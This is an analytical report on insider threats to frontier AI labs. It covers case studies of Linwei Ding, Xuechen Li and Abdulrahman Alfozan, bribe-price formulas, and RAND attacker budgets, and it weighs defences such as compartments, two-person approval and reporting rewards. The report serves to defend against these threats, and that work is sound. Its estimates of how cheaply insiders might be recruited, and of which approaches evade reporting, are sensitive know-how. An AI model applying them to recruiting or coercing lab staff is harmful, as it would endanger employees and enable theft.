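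American law protects some whistleblowers. Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, a person may reveal a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of the law. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has also barred large AI developers from punishing certain employees who report a catastrophic risk to the authorities. Neither law gives general permission to send a company's secrets to a newspaper.

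Leaks to the press are harder to classify. Seven of the 67 recent offenders in Herbig's database leaked classified information, and prosecutors used espionage laws against them even though the recipients were often journalists. If an AI lab employee posted model weights online as a protest, every hostile state and criminal group could download them for free.

Labs have a practical reason to distinguish critics from traitors. If employees can report a serious safety concern without losing their job and shares, they have less reason to trust a sympathetic stranger. If the lab treats every critic as a traitor, staff may conclude that reporting a concern lawfully is as dangerous as breaking the law.

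### Pressure on relatives and the duty to assist a state

Coercion was a motive for only 11 of Herbig's 209 offenders, and it has not been the main motive for any of them since 1980. She explains that the two most common threats became much less effective. Before 1989, communist governments could threaten Americans' relatives who were trapped in Eastern Europe. Blackmailers could threaten to reveal that someone was gay, which became less frightening as American law and attitudes changed.

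The low figure is only partly reassuring for AI labs. Herbig's database covers American citizens, most of them born in the United States, while labs recruit from all over the world. Many of their researchers have parents or siblings in countries where the state can arrest people almost at will. RAND cites an accusation that Russia forced Ukrainian intelligence officers to spy by threatening to kill their families, and reports that China has intimidated and coerced exiles and others around the world on a scale that no other country matches. None of this concerns AI staff, but it suggests that some governments are willing to use such methods.

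A threat changes the calculation because refusing is no longer free. Let K be the money value of the harm that the employee expects if they refuse. With p as the chance of being caught, W as forfeitable pay, D as the cost of prison and disgrace, and m as the moral cost, the smallest acceptable bribe becomes

B = [p(W + D) + m − K] ÷ (1 − p)

A hypothetical scientist has $6 million of forfeitable pay, puts the cost of prison at $5 million, has no moral objection to spying and faces a 30 percent chance of being caught. Any threat the scientist would pay more than $3.3 million to avoid reduces the required bribe to zero. If the scientist valued a parent's safety at $20 million, the lab would have to raise forfeitable pay to about $62 million to offset a threat to that parent. Many people would put no limit on what they would pay to avoid such a threat.

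A rich employee may be able to pay for relatives to move abroad, if the government lets them leave. A lab can also reduce K by helping with visas or putting the employee in touch with the police, but only if the employee dares to tell someone.

A state can also claim a legal right to its citizens' help. Article 7 of China's National Intelligence Law, in force since June 2017, requires organisations and citizens to support, assist and cooperate with state intelligence work in accordance with the law. Article 14 allows intelligence agencies to request that help. Critics have read these provisions as obliging Chinese citizens and companies to spy on demand anywhere in the world.

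Lawyers for the Chinese telecoms company Huawei disagreed, telling the US communications regulator in 2018 that Chinese law did not allow the government to make companies plant spying tools in their equipment, and that the intelligence law did not apply to Huawei's foreign subsidiaries. Article 8 of the intelligence law also requires intelligence work to respect human rights and people's lawful interests. Donald Clarke, an American specialist in Chinese law, replied that the wording matters very little, because the Chinese government can put pressure on people and companies regardless of its statutes.

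Clarke's argument seems more relevant to a lab employee than the exact reach of Article 7. Chinese police cannot enforce the law in San Francisco, but they can question a parent in Shanghai, stop a sister from travelling or make it unsafe for the employee to go home. An employee with no relatives or property in China has little to fear from the law, but one with family there may have a great deal to fear, even as a citizen of another country. Britain and Australia also have laws under which officials can secretly order technology companies to assist them.

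Blackmail can also begin with a small improper favour, such as copying a file, which the recruiter calls trivial at first and later threatens to report. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also warn that a foreign service may arrange a long romantic relationship to get information. They think such targeting is easier because frontier researchers form a small community and often meet at the same conferences.

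### The danger of treating nationality as guilt

Naturalised citizens made up 17 percent of the spies in Herbig and Wiskoff's study, but only 3.8 percent of the US population in 2000. Foreign intelligence services had recruited 46 percent of the naturalised spies and 17 percent of those born in the United States. These differences are too large to ignore, but they are a poor reason to suspect individuals.

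Only about 26 of the 150 spies, or 17 percent, were naturalised citizens. They were spread over more than half a century, and the United States had nearly 11 million naturalised citizens in 2000. Most of the 11 million never had access to secrets, so the rate of spying among those who did must have been higher, but the study does not give it. The gap also partly reflects foreign services' preference for recruits with ties to their own country. The other 83 percent of the spies were born American, including Ames, Hanssen and Walker. Even among the 30 recent offenders with divided loyalties, 13 were born in the United States.

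Mistaken suspicion has done serious damage before. In 1950 the US government withdrew the security clearance of Qian Xuesen, a Chinese-born rocket scientist at the California Institute of Technology, because it suspected him of communist ties. Fearing that a rival would gain his knowledge, it kept him under restrictions for five years, but then let him leave for China, where he led the development of the country's missiles.

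In 2018 the Justice Department began the China Initiative, a programme of prosecutions aimed at Chinese economic espionage. Several cases against academics failed. A judge acquitted Anming Hu of the University of Tennessee in 2021, and prosecutors dropped charges against Gang Chen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in January 2022. The department ended the programme the following month, after critics complained that it treated people of Chinese origin as suspects.

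A lab that excluded staff by nationality would lose skilled people and still be exposed to someone like Montes, the daughter of a US Army doctor. The policy would also give the remaining foreign-born staff a grievance and make them less likely to report a threat against their families. It makes more sense to restrict access to the most sensitive secrets for everyone and to offer confidential help to anyone under pressure. As part of this, the lab can ask staff about relatives abroad, provided that nobody loses their job for answering honestly.

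### When the employee does not know who is buying

In a false flag approach, the recruiter pretends to act for someone else and can conceal both the buyer and the purpose. The employee doesn't know they are being asked to commit treason, so they never consider what price would be enough. RAND points out that most people instead imagine a foreign agent who has to persuade an employee to betray the company knowingly.

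Bergersen believed his secrets were going to Taiwan. The buyer, Tai Shen Kuo, was a Taiwanese-born businessman in New Orleans who was working for Chinese intelligence. Kuo met Bergersen in 2006, paid for trips to Las Vegas and said he was setting up a defence consulting firm that would need partners. He first asked for open reports and later for classified ones, including American plans for arms sales to Taiwan. An FBI camera in a rental car recorded him putting a bundle of cash in Bergersen's shirt pocket. A court sentenced Bergersen to 57 months in prison.

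Bergersen knew that he was breaking the law, since he says in the recording that he will go to jail if anyone finds out. Kuo's lie concealed which country would benefit. Giving secrets to Taiwan, a partner of the United States, presumably seemed much less serious to Bergersen than giving them to China. That would have reduced the moral cost, m, even though he still feared prison.

Kuo used a milder story with James Fondren, a retired Air Force officer with a struggling consulting business. Kuo asked him for opinion papers on behalf of a friend in Hong Kong, whom he described as an academic, and paid $800 to $1,500 for each. Fondren wrote 30 papers between 1997 and 2008, which would have earned him $24,000 to $45,000 in total. During that time he took a job with the US military's Pacific Command and began to include classified information. Kuo told him that the papers were going to officials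 in Taiwan. Herbig doubts that Fondren believed this, because he had met the real recipient in China, so the story may have served more as an excuse than as a deception.

Someone who sees nothing wrong in a request may not need a bribe. RAND gives the example of an offer to pay an employee to try out a new product. If the employee thinks the work is legitimate, they see no chance of punishment, so p is zero and the pay they could forfeit doesn't affect their price. They would accept an ordinary fee for a few hours of work, whether they stand to lose $40,000 or $18 million.

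Deception also makes the approach less risky for the buyer. An open offer from a foreign service could cause a diplomatic scandal if the employee reported it. If the recruiter posed as a consultant or a campaigner, the report may lead investigators to the wrong people.

A recruiter seeking algorithmic insights may not need a false job offer. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe elicitation, in which someone steers an apparently innocent conversation towards a secret. AI researchers are used to discussing their work, and they may not know exactly which details their company wants to protect. The experts consulted for the study rated human intelligence methods as highly feasible for all attackers, from the weakest to the strongest, which suggests that not every attacker has to outbid a lab's salaries.

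High pay gives some protection against Kuo's method. Fondren needed clients, and Kuo was the only one he had. An engineer with millions of dollars in shares has little reason to write papers for $1,000 each, and might wonder why a stranger was offering the work. But the same engineer might explain a training method for free over dinner at a conference, because the other person seemed to understand it.

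## Insider cases at AI companies

None of the known prosecutions and lawsuits over insiders at AI companies involves a plain cash bribe to anyone at a frontier lab. Linwei Ding, who stole AI secrets from Google, wanted to run a start-up. Xuechen Li, whom xAI accuses of copying its files, was leaving for a job at OpenAI. Prosecutors say that Abdulrahman Alfozan, an OpenAI engineer, hid a recorder in an executive conference room, but no motive is known.

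### Linwei Ding

Google hired Ding in 2019 to work on software for the data centres where it trains large AI models. From May 2022 he copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential material to a personal account, according to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. The pages described Google's own AI chips and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. They could have saved a company building large data centres years of work, but would have been of little use to a criminal gang.

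In June 2022 the head of a young Chinese technology company emailed Ding several times about an offer to become its chief technology officer, according to the Justice Department's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft*, a summary of the indictment. The indictment put the salary at 100,000 yuan a month, then about $14,800, plus a bonus and shares. Ding spent the following winter in China meeting potential investors, who were told that he owned 20 percent of the company.

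Neither of the Justice Department's announcements gives Ding's pay at Google. Alphabet, Google's parent, reported that its median employee earned about $280,000 in 2022, including shares. If Ding earned the same, the Chinese salary of about $178,000 a year would have been a pay cut of $102,000, or roughly $410,000 over four years. A 20 percent stake would make up for that loss if the company were worth

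$410,000 ÷ 0.2 ≈ $2 million

which is a low value for a technology start-up with outside investors. Shares in a new company also cost the buyer almost nothing at first. They become valuable only if the business succeeds, and stolen designs could help it do so.

The offer may not have prompted the thefts, since Ding made his first upload on 21 May, about three weeks before the emails. Prosecutors said the company was already courting him when he began, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026), but he may also have wanted the files for his own use.

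By May 2023 he had founded his own company, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology. According to the US State Department, the start-up programme MiraclePlus gave it seed money in return for a stake (ABC News, *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer*, 2026). One of the company's documents referred to its experience with Google's computing platform and included the line "we just need to replicate and upgrade it".

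At that point Ding no longer needed a buyer. Unlike an insider who sells a secret, a founder who uses one can hope to keep much of its value after investors take their share. A lab's salary then has to compete with what the founder hopes to earn from the company, which may be far too optimistic. Labs already lose researchers to lawful start-ups for the same reason.

Ding stayed on Google's payroll until the end of 2023 while starting his own company. The indictment alleges that in December 2023 a colleague used Ding's badge to make him appear to be at work in the United States when he was in China. Google's pay gave him little reason to be honest unless he thought he might lose it.

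In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. The judge threw out the espionage counts in August because prosecutors had not proved that Ding intended or knew that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government. The judge wrote that the theft was "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", Law360 reported. Prosecutors had pointed to Ding's application to a government talent programme in Shanghai, in which he wrote of helping China match the best computing infrastructure abroad. But he applied in late 2023, months after he finished uploading the files.

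The judge sentenced Ding to 12 months in prison. The Justice Department is appealing against the loss of the espionage counts, and Ding is appealing against his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

The earlier examples put the cost of prison at $5 million, with Peter Williams's sentence of more than seven years as a guide. On the same assumptions, a one-year sentence costs about $690,000, made up of $490,000 for lost freedom and $200,000 for lost earnings. With a 30 percent chance of capture and no moral objection, the smallest acceptable bribes become:

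- scientist with $6 million of forfeitable pay: $2.9 million, down from $4.7 million
- technician with $300,000 of forfeitable pay: about $420,000, down from $2.3 million

If employees came to expect sentences like Ding's, labs would have to rely more on pay as a deterrent, and deterrence would weaken most among the staff with the least to lose.

### Xuechen Li

Li was an engineer at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. xAI sued him in August 2025, alleging that he had copied confidential files the month before, after accepting a job at OpenAI and selling about $7 million of his xAI shares. The $7 million came from his own shares, so it does not count as a payment for secrets.

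Valuable shares don't always keep an employee at a lab. If xAI's account is right, Li had already sold his and decided to leave, so the threat of dismissal could hardly have deterred him.

But he still had the new job to lose. In September 2025 a court temporarily barred him from working on generative AI for OpenAI or any other competitor. A high salary at a rival can therefore deter employees from stealing from the lab they are leaving, provided they expect the rival to withdraw the offer if it learned of a theft. The estimates of forfeitable pay for employees about to resign leave out pay from the new job, so those employees may be somewhat harder to bribe than the estimates imply.

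xAI also sued OpenAI, accusing it of stealing trade secrets by hiring xAI's staff. On 15 June 2026 Judge Rita Lin dismissed that case. She ruled that xAI had failed to show that OpenAI induced Li to take trade secrets, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk's xAI* (2026). xAI had already rewritten its complaint once, and she did not allow it to try again. It still had not plausibly alleged that OpenAI knowingly obtained or used confidential information from former xAI employees, Law360's *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI* reported.

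The ruling concerned OpenAI's conduct and did not settle whether Li took the files, but it weakens the idea that the job was a disguised bribe. An employee may copy files without being asked, perhaps to make a good start in the new job or to keep a record of their own work.

### The recorder at OpenAI

The FBI arrested Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi citizen, on 9 October 2026. He had worked at OpenAI since July 2025 and at Meta before that. Prosecutors charged him with one count of "using or endeavoring to use a device to intercept oral communications", according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Employee Charged Over Hidden Recording Device* (2026), which summarises the Justice Department's announcement. He pleaded not guilty on 6 November. The maximum penalty is five years in prison and a fine of $250,000.

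According to the complaint, OpenAI staff found a recorder on 30 September, wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television. They concluded that someone had installed it about two days earlier. Cameras had filmed Alfozan near the television's room on several dates, although he had no permission to enter it. On 5 October he went in and appeared to look behind the television, the complaint alleges. The same day, security staff opened a bag left in another room and found a similar device with his wallet and identity card.

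Officials believe the listening device was meant to capture sensitive conversations about OpenAI's technology, according to ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026). If so, the case shows how an insider can reach secrets far above their own level. Alfozan worked on OpenAI's product team and had no authority to join meetings in that room. A buyer who wanted to know what executives said there could have approached anyone who could enter it, including people who earned a small fraction of an executive's pay.

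Prosecutors have described links to Saudi Arabia, mostly while arguing that he might flee. They said he had booked one-way tickets there for himself, his wife and their newborn son for 12 October, and that the Saudi government initially paid for the wife's and son's seats. When the family did not take that flight, a member of the Saudi military booked the wife and son one-way business-class seats to Qatar, according to *OpenAI会议室窃听案* (2026) from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. The wife and son left the United States soon after his arrest. His lawyers replied that the service member was his wife's brother-in-law, and that she had left because of a visa problem and planned to return.

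Prosecutors also cited his frequent contact with an unnamed member of the Saudi royal family, according to Al-Monitor's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026). The published allegations do not include any claim that this person, or anyone else, asked for the recordings or paid for them. The air fares would have been very small as a bribe for a man who reportedly offered $1 million of assets to secure bail. They might be a sign that someone was helping the family leave, but relatives and governments can do that for innocent reasons.

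A judge denied Alfozan bail in October despite a $1 million asset pledge backed by the Saudi consulate (EconoTimes, *Judge Denies Former OpenAI Engineer Bail Despite $1 Million Asset Pledge*, 2026). By late November he was free on bond (Combs, *Saudi man suspected of spying on OpenAI released on bond*, 2026). His salary and shares at OpenAI are not public, and he may have earned far more or less than the company's average of at least $1.7 million a year.

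The charge requires prosecutors to prove only that he installed the device to record conversations, so a trial may never establish his motive. Possible motives for recording executives include selling what they say, curiosity, and learning about one's own prospects at the company.

### Jobs and companies instead of bribes

Prosecutors have also charged three Silicon Valley engineers, Samaneh Ghandali, Mohammadjavad Khosravi and Soroor Ghandali, with conspiring to steal trade secrets from Google and other technology companies, theft and attempted theft of trade secrets, and obstruction of justice. They allegedly sent confidential data to places including Iran, according to the Justice Department's *Silicon Valley Engineers Charged With Stealing Trade Secrets From Leading Tech Companies*. None of the charges requires proof that anyone paid them.

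In the table, a dash means that there is no sound basis for an entry.

| Insider | Lawful pay or wealth | Offered or hoped for | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ding (Google) | – | post at about $178,000 a year and a 20% stake (alleged); later his own start-up | convicted of theft; 12 months in prison; both sides appealing |
| Li (xAI) | sold about $7m of xAI shares (alleged) | a job at OpenAI | sued by xAI; separate suit against OpenAI dismissed |
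| Alfozan (OpenAI) | offered $1m of assets for bail | – | pleaded not guilty; free on bond |
| Ghandali, Khosravi and Ghandali (Google and others) | – | – | indicted |

In the cases where the record shows what the insider hoped to gain, it was a career move. Money may also have mattered. A prosecutor accused Ding of trying to enrich himself, and a fifth of a successful company could be worth more than any recorded payment to a spy. Running the company would also have given him status, and his talent programme application appealed to China's national goals. He may have meant that appeal sincerely, or he may just have known what officials liked to read.

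When a lab pays more, rivals have to offer more to hire its staff. But an employee who leaves to start a company gets a stake with no fixed price, and investors may value it more because the founder comes from a famous lab. Ding told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

The Ding and Li cases also suggest that labs should watch for copying when people are about to leave. Ding downloaded the stolen files to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned, and Li allegedly took files shortly before leaving xAI. But a check limited to an employee's last month would have come too late to stop Ding's original uploads, which began about 19 months before he left.

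### Cases that never become public

These cases prove that people with good jobs at AI companies sometimes steal from them, and Ding's shows that an insider may do so without a cash bribe. They cannot show how common bribery is, because it is reasonably clear what the insider hoped to gain in only two of them, Ding's and Li's. Even if half of all insider thefts at AI labs involved a bribe, two cases picked at random would include no bribe a quarter of the time.

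The public cases also overrepresent methods that leave evidence. Copying thousands of pages leaves records that a company can search when an employee resigns, and someone may find a recorder. An employee who takes cash to describe a training method from memory leaves much less evidence. Suppose ten departing employees copy files and ten others sell what they know for cash. If half of the copying but only a twentieth of the selling becomes public, the public record will contain about five cases of copying and most likely none of bribery.

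A lab that catches someone may also prefer to dismiss them quietly, since a trial can reveal what the thief took and worry investors. A lab has more reason to go to court when it can blame a competitor, as xAI tried to do. This makes disputes over hiring more visible than bribes from foreign governments or criminals. Prosecutors tend to bring the charges they can prove. Even after an 11-day trial, they could not convince the judge that Ding meant to help a government, and secret payments through an intermediary might be just as hard to prove.

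Some apparent thefts may also be mistakes or misunderstandings. Employees may keep old work files without meaning to use them, and a company that sues a former employee has a reason to describe the conduct in the worst way. The number of accusations could therefore overstate one kind of theft while the public record misses others.

The record also lags behind events. Prosecutors charged Ding in March 2024, 22 months after his first upload, and his thefts came before the sharp rise in AI pay. If a lab employee accepted a bribe in October 2026, a similar delay would mean it did not appear in court papers until August 2028.

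## How many people have access, and what an attacker can spend

A buyer who wants a lab's secrets needs only one willing person with enough access, so the buyer has to meet the lowest price among the people who could supply the secrets, not the average employee's price.

That price can be far below the typical one. Suppose the people with access would typically want $4.7 million, the earlier estimate for a well-paid scientist, and about two-thirds of them would ask for between $940,000 and $23.5 million. If the prices follow a lognormal distribution (a bell curve in which each step multiplies the price instead of adding to it), there is an even chance that the cheapest of 200 people would act for $61,000 or less. With 20 people, that figure rises to about $250,000. Doubling the scientist's forfeitable pay, from $6 million to $12 million, raises the typical price by only about half. If every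 other price rose by the same proportion, the cheapest of the 200 would still want only about $95,000.

### Who can reach the secrets

Besides researchers, the engineers who keep training systems running and the IT staff who manage accounts work with many algorithmic techniques, and executives see them in slides. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that the risk of a leak generally grows with the number of employees and contractors who handle an insight.

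Support staff may have physical access. RAND describes attackers who posed as overnight janitors at a Japanese bank's London office and installed keyloggers, which record what people type, to try to steal hundreds of millions of pounds. Real cleaners can enter the same rooms and are usually among the lowest-paid people in the building. Outside firms that configure servers, manage cloud spending or handle security alerts may also see a lab's data. Hackers once broke into the US government's personnel office with a credential stolen from a subcontractor, but someone who worked there could have sold it to them instead.

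Cloud providers' employees are a disputed case. In its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), a safety policy, Anthropic promises less protection against "insiders" than against most other attackers. *Anthropic is probably not meeting its RSP security*, a critical essay, argues that the word covers only people who work at Anthropic. On that reading, Anthropic has promised to stop thieves at Amazon and Google who have lasting access to the machines that process its weights. Anthropic's side replied that the company is well protected against partners' staff who have physical access to the machines but no authorised access to the weights.

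Even an accurate list of accounts would leave out some people who know a lab's methods. An engineer without permission to open the original files can still learn a method from an AI coding assistant that has access to the whole codebase. Former employees also remember what they learned. If 20 people know a training method and five of them leave and are replaced each year, 40 people will know it after four years, and half of them will no longer have a salary at the lab to lose.

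No frontier lab appears to have published how many people can reach its weights. RAND proposes that a lab that wants to stop criminal syndicates and insiders let at most 100 people run their own code on the weights, with a cap on how much data comes out. The lab would let at most 50 people work with the weights directly on an isolated network, and at most 20 make copies.

### The chance of one willing person

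Let a be the chance that any one person would agree to a particular offer, and n the number of people with access. If their decisions are independent, the chance that at least one would agree is

1 − (1 − a)^n

Nobody knows the true value of a, the chance that any one person with access would accept an offer. With an invented figure of 0.5 percent, the chance that at least one person would accept is about 63 percent in a group of 200 and 10 percent in a group of 20. The table also shows the results if a is 0.05 percent.

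| People with access | At least one willing, if a = 0.5% | At least one willing, if a = 0.05% |
|---|---|---|
| 20 (RAND's limit for copying weights) | 10% | 1% |
| 50 (RAND's limit for direct access) | 22% | 2% |
| 100 (RAND's limit for restricted output) | 39% | 5% |
| 200 | 63% | 10% |
| 5,300 (all of Anthropic's staff) | almost 100% | 93% |

Cutting the number of people with access by 90% therefore helps about as much as making everyone ten times as loyal, and a lab has much more control over access than over loyalty.

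The independence assumption is doubtful, because colleagues have the same managers, projects and share price. If a cancelled project leaves a whole team bitter, several people may become willing at once. For the same average value of a, this makes the chance of finding at least one willing person lower than in the table, but a buyer who finds one may well find another.

### Recruiters have to find that person

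The existence of a willing employee does not mean that a recruiter will find them. Suppose a recruiter approaches people at random, and half of those who refuse report the approach, which ends the attempt. The chance of reaching a willing person before the first report is

0.005 ÷ (0.005 + 0.995 × 0.5) ≈ 1 percent

On average, the search would end after two approaches. This is practically the same whether 20 people have access or 200, because someone will almost certainly report the recruiter long before the recruiter runs out of people to approach. Restricting access therefore does little against random approaches, while a habit of reporting them is very effective.

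A report does not always stop the buyer for good. The employee may not know who was behind the offer, and a state whose officers are safely abroad can try again. Ten separate searches of this kind would have about a 10 percent chance of producing at least one success.

Recruiters also have good reason not to choose at random. If they could pick out people with a 10 percent chance of agreeing, a search would succeed 18 percent of the time. If it were also true that only a tenth of those who refused reported the approach, it would succeed 53 percent of the time. Deception could easily reduce reporting that much, since an employee who turns down what looks like ordinary consulting work has no obvious reason to tell anyone. Friends and relatives brought in many of the recent recruits in Herbig's data. They have an advantage because they know who is unhappy and can expect anyone who refuses to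 keep quiet.

Volunteers avoid the problem because the attacker doesn't have to approach loyal staff, who might refuse and report it. This may be partly why volunteers outnumber recruits in the same data. Against volunteers, a lab has to rely on limiting access, monitoring its systems and hearing from colleagues who notice something odd. RAND cites a US Defense Department report which found that people had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest in almost 40 percent of cases where a court convicted an employee of taking data.

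The Tesla employee who reported a $1 million offer shows how much one report can achieve, but staff need to know what to report and to whom. RAND suggests that security teams stage recruitment approaches to see whether employees report them. It also recommends giving staff a way to report outside the company, such as to the FBI, in case a senior person is involved. That could have helped at Trenchant, where Peter Williams oversaw the investigation into his own thefts.

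### RAND's five budgets

RAND's 2024 study *Securing AI Model Weights* sorts attackers into five levels of operational capacity, based on their staff, time, budget and infrastructure. Each level's budget is the most an attacker could spend on one operation. Experts helped score how likely attackers at each level would be to succeed with different methods, and bribery and extortion received identical scores.

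| Type of operation | People and time | Budget | Score for bribery and for extortion | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amateur | one person, several days | $1,000 | 1 | up to 20% |
| Professional but opportunistic | one person, several weeks | $10,000 | 1 | up to 20% |
| Criminal syndicate or insider | ten people, several months | $1 million | 4 | 60–80% |
| Standard operation by a leading state | 100 people, a year | $10 million | 4 | 60–80% |
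| Top priority of a leading state | 1,000 people, several years | $1 billion | 5 | over 80% |

The scores are for an attack on an average technology company with only basic, widely available security. They also count partial success, meaning any step that brings the attacker closer to the weights. A bribed employee's password could count even if the attacker still had to defeat several other defences. The third row therefore doesn't show that $1 million will probably buy a set of model weights.

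RAND's bribery score also covers people who help as a favour, out of revenge or for a cause, and some of them would cost nothing. Each score describes the most capable attacker in its class, and the $1 million class includes disgruntled employees, who already have access. The experts' opinions of human intelligence methods varied widely, so the scores are rough averages.

Still, the score rises from 1 to 4 between budgets of $10,000 and $1 million, and another tenfold increase does not change it. The bands are wide enough that the score could stay the same despite some improvement, but the experts evidently did not think bribery required a state's resources. They did think a state's resources were needed to place a trained agent in a job at the company, which scored 1, 1, 1, 3 and 5.

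Algorithmic insights are harder for labs to protect than weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report high ratings for human intelligence methods even when the attacker has $1,000. The 2026 study added methods that barely matter for weights, including drawing secrets out of people in conversation and learning them from former employees, so these ratings do not mean that an amateur can now bribe a researcher.

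### The budgets beside the estimated prices

The next table compares the budgets with the reservation prices and converted bribes estimated earlier. The first row uses the same formula for an outsourced support worker who would lose $1,600 if dismissed, does not fear prison and thinks there is a 30 percent chance of being caught.

| Insider | Estimated price | Smallest budget that covers it |
|---|---|---|
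| Support worker on $5,000 a year | $700 | $1,000 |
| Technician, for a small first favour | $3,000 | $10,000 |
| Scientist, for a small first favour | $61,000 | $1 million |
| Technician who sees a 5% chance of capture | $280,000 | $1 million |
| Scientist who sees a 5% chance of capture | $580,000 | $1 million |
| Technician who sees a 30% chance of capture | $2.3 million | $10 million |
| Scientist who sees a 30% chance of capture | $4.7 million | $10 million |
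| Another Ames, adjusted for inflation only | $6.7 million | $10 million |
| Another Ames, in proportion to pay | $46 million | $1 billion |
| Researcher worth $60 million, if money matters less to the rich | $101 million | $1 billion |

Despite the gap in their pay, the same class of attacker can afford both the scientist and the technician, whether they see a 5 percent or a 30 percent chance of being caught. At 30 percent, both become too expensive for a $1 million operation.

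Pay alone can put an employee's price beyond what some attackers can spend, but at great expense. At a 30 percent chance of capture, an employee who has no moral objection and puts the cost of prison at $5 million would need $18.3 million of forfeitable pay before their price passed $10 million, and $2.3 billion before it passed $1 billion.

The budgets are only a rough limit on bribes. A criminal group that paid $580,000 would have little left for the rest of the operation. But a buyer can pay in instalments out of what the secret earns, as Williams's buyer promised to do. A state may find even the higher prices reasonable. In the 80,000 Hours interview *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*, Nevo, who led RAND's study of model weights, said that direct access to the weights saves a thief at least hundreds of millions of dollars.

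### Fewer people and two-person approval

A lab can reduce both the number of insiders and what each one can sell. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend dividing insights into compartments, and they illustrate this with an invented lab where a data specialist, Dr. Chen, wants to know how a secret training recipe depends on the data. In the most open version of the lab, a colleague pastes the whole recipe into a channel that dozens of people can read. Under a need-to-know rule, Chen gets a summary of the part that affects her work. Under stricter rules, the lab also logs the transfer and looks for people who request material from many compartments. At the strictest level, she does not know who works on the recipe.

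If a buyer needed one person from each of two 20-person compartments, the chance that both contained someone willing would be about 0.9 percent, compared with 10 percent for a single compartment. But compartments also make it harder for AI researchers to combine ideas from different areas, which is often how they make progress.

To protect model weights, RAND suggests limiting how much data each researcher can take out. At one gigabyte a month, a person would need about 83 years to remove a one-terabyte model. A compressed or partial copy might be good enough, so RAND advises labs to assume that the useful size is at least ten times smaller. Removing a copy one-tenth the size would still take one person more than eight years, so an attacker could not get the model this way by bribing a single researcher. The limit would hinder researchers whose tools need full access to the weights, including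 popular software for debugging and for studying how models work internally.

Two-person approval means that nobody can carry out a sensitive action alone. With 20 authorised people and a 0.5 percent chance that each is willing, the chance that at least two are willing is about 0.4 percent. With 200 people it is 26 percent, so the rule works much better in a small group. The two willing people also have to find each other, or the buyer has to find both and risk being reported again. These figures treat each person's willingness as independent, so they understate the danger from close friends who share a grievance.

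The rule is useless if an engineer can get around it by forcing a change through or opening the files another way. RAND's stricter standard also requires a wait of at least 24 hours before changes to the code that controls access to the weights take effect, so that other people have time to object. Every urgent repair to that code would have to wait too.

### Monitoring and vetting

Monitoring raises the price only if employees believe it works, so RAND recommends telling them that the lab records their use of the weights. Labs can also give each person a slightly different version of a sensitive document, so they can trace a leaked copy. Compulsory holidays and job rotation help because whoever takes over may notice something wrong. None of these measures would reliably catch an employee who passes on a method from memory.

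Stronger programmes intrude much further into private life. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe a system for protecting insights against a leading state, which combines building-entry records, travel to risky places, unusual meetings and the content of messages. Staff with access to the most sensitive insights would have to disclose relationships that could be used to pressure them. At the highest level, employees could not work on these insights from home, would need permission to travel, and might have to live at or beside the lab.

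Surveillance can reduce loyalty enough to outweigh its deterrent effect. In the earlier example, better monitoring raised the price of recruiting the technician from $280,000 to $590,000. If the monitoring also made the technician resentful enough to value harming the lab at $500,000, the price would drop to about $33,000.

RAND recommends that labs check the background of every employee and, every six months, screen those with access to weights or sensitive systems. Many loyal staff would regularly face questions about their money, family and travel. The strictest standard for insights would limit access to people cleared by one national government, which could exclude many of a lab's best researchers.

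The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted mostly agreed that strong protection against capable states was necessary and would be costly, but they disagreed about whether it was worth the cost. A lab could adopt the basic levels of protection now with little burden. Secure buildings and government clearances can take years, so a lab that waits until it needs them will get them too late.

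### Help for staff and rewards for reporting

Help that costs very little compared with staff pay could keep some employees from betraying the lab. An emergency loan to cover Aldrich Ames's debts might have removed his immediate reason for selling secrets, though perhaps not his wish for more money. Confidential counselling or legal help might do the same for someone going through a divorce or under threat from a foreign government. Employees will ask for help only if they trust the lab not to take away their access or their job as a result. The lab may sometimes have to restrict access anyway, and would need to explain in advance when it would do so.

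A reward for reporting an approach raises the price directly, because an employee who accepts the bribe gives up the reward. Let G be the reward. With p as the perceived chance of capture, W as forfeitable pay, D as the cost of prison and disgrace, and m as the moral cost, the smallest acceptable bribe becomes

B = [p(W + D) + m + G] ÷ (1 − p)

If an employee who takes a bribe has a 5 percent chance of being caught, a $100,000 reward for reporting the approach raises the price of recruiting that employee by about $105,000. A lab would have to add $2 million to the employee's forfeitable pay for the same effect, because taking the bribe always means giving up the reward, while the pay is lost only if the employee is caught. The lab pays the reward only when somebody reports a genuine approach. The reward may also persuade more of the employees who turn down a bribe to report it, which reduces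 a recruiter's chance of finding anyone who will accept.

A large reward for reporting recruitment attempts could tempt people to invent them or to treat every friendly stranger as a spy. Rewards for accusing colleagues would be more dangerous, since they could turn ordinary disputes into security investigations. A lab could reduce these problems by paying only for reports of attempts to recruit the employee personally, and only after checking them. Some false alarms would remain, and researchers might become more reluctant to talk to people outside the company.
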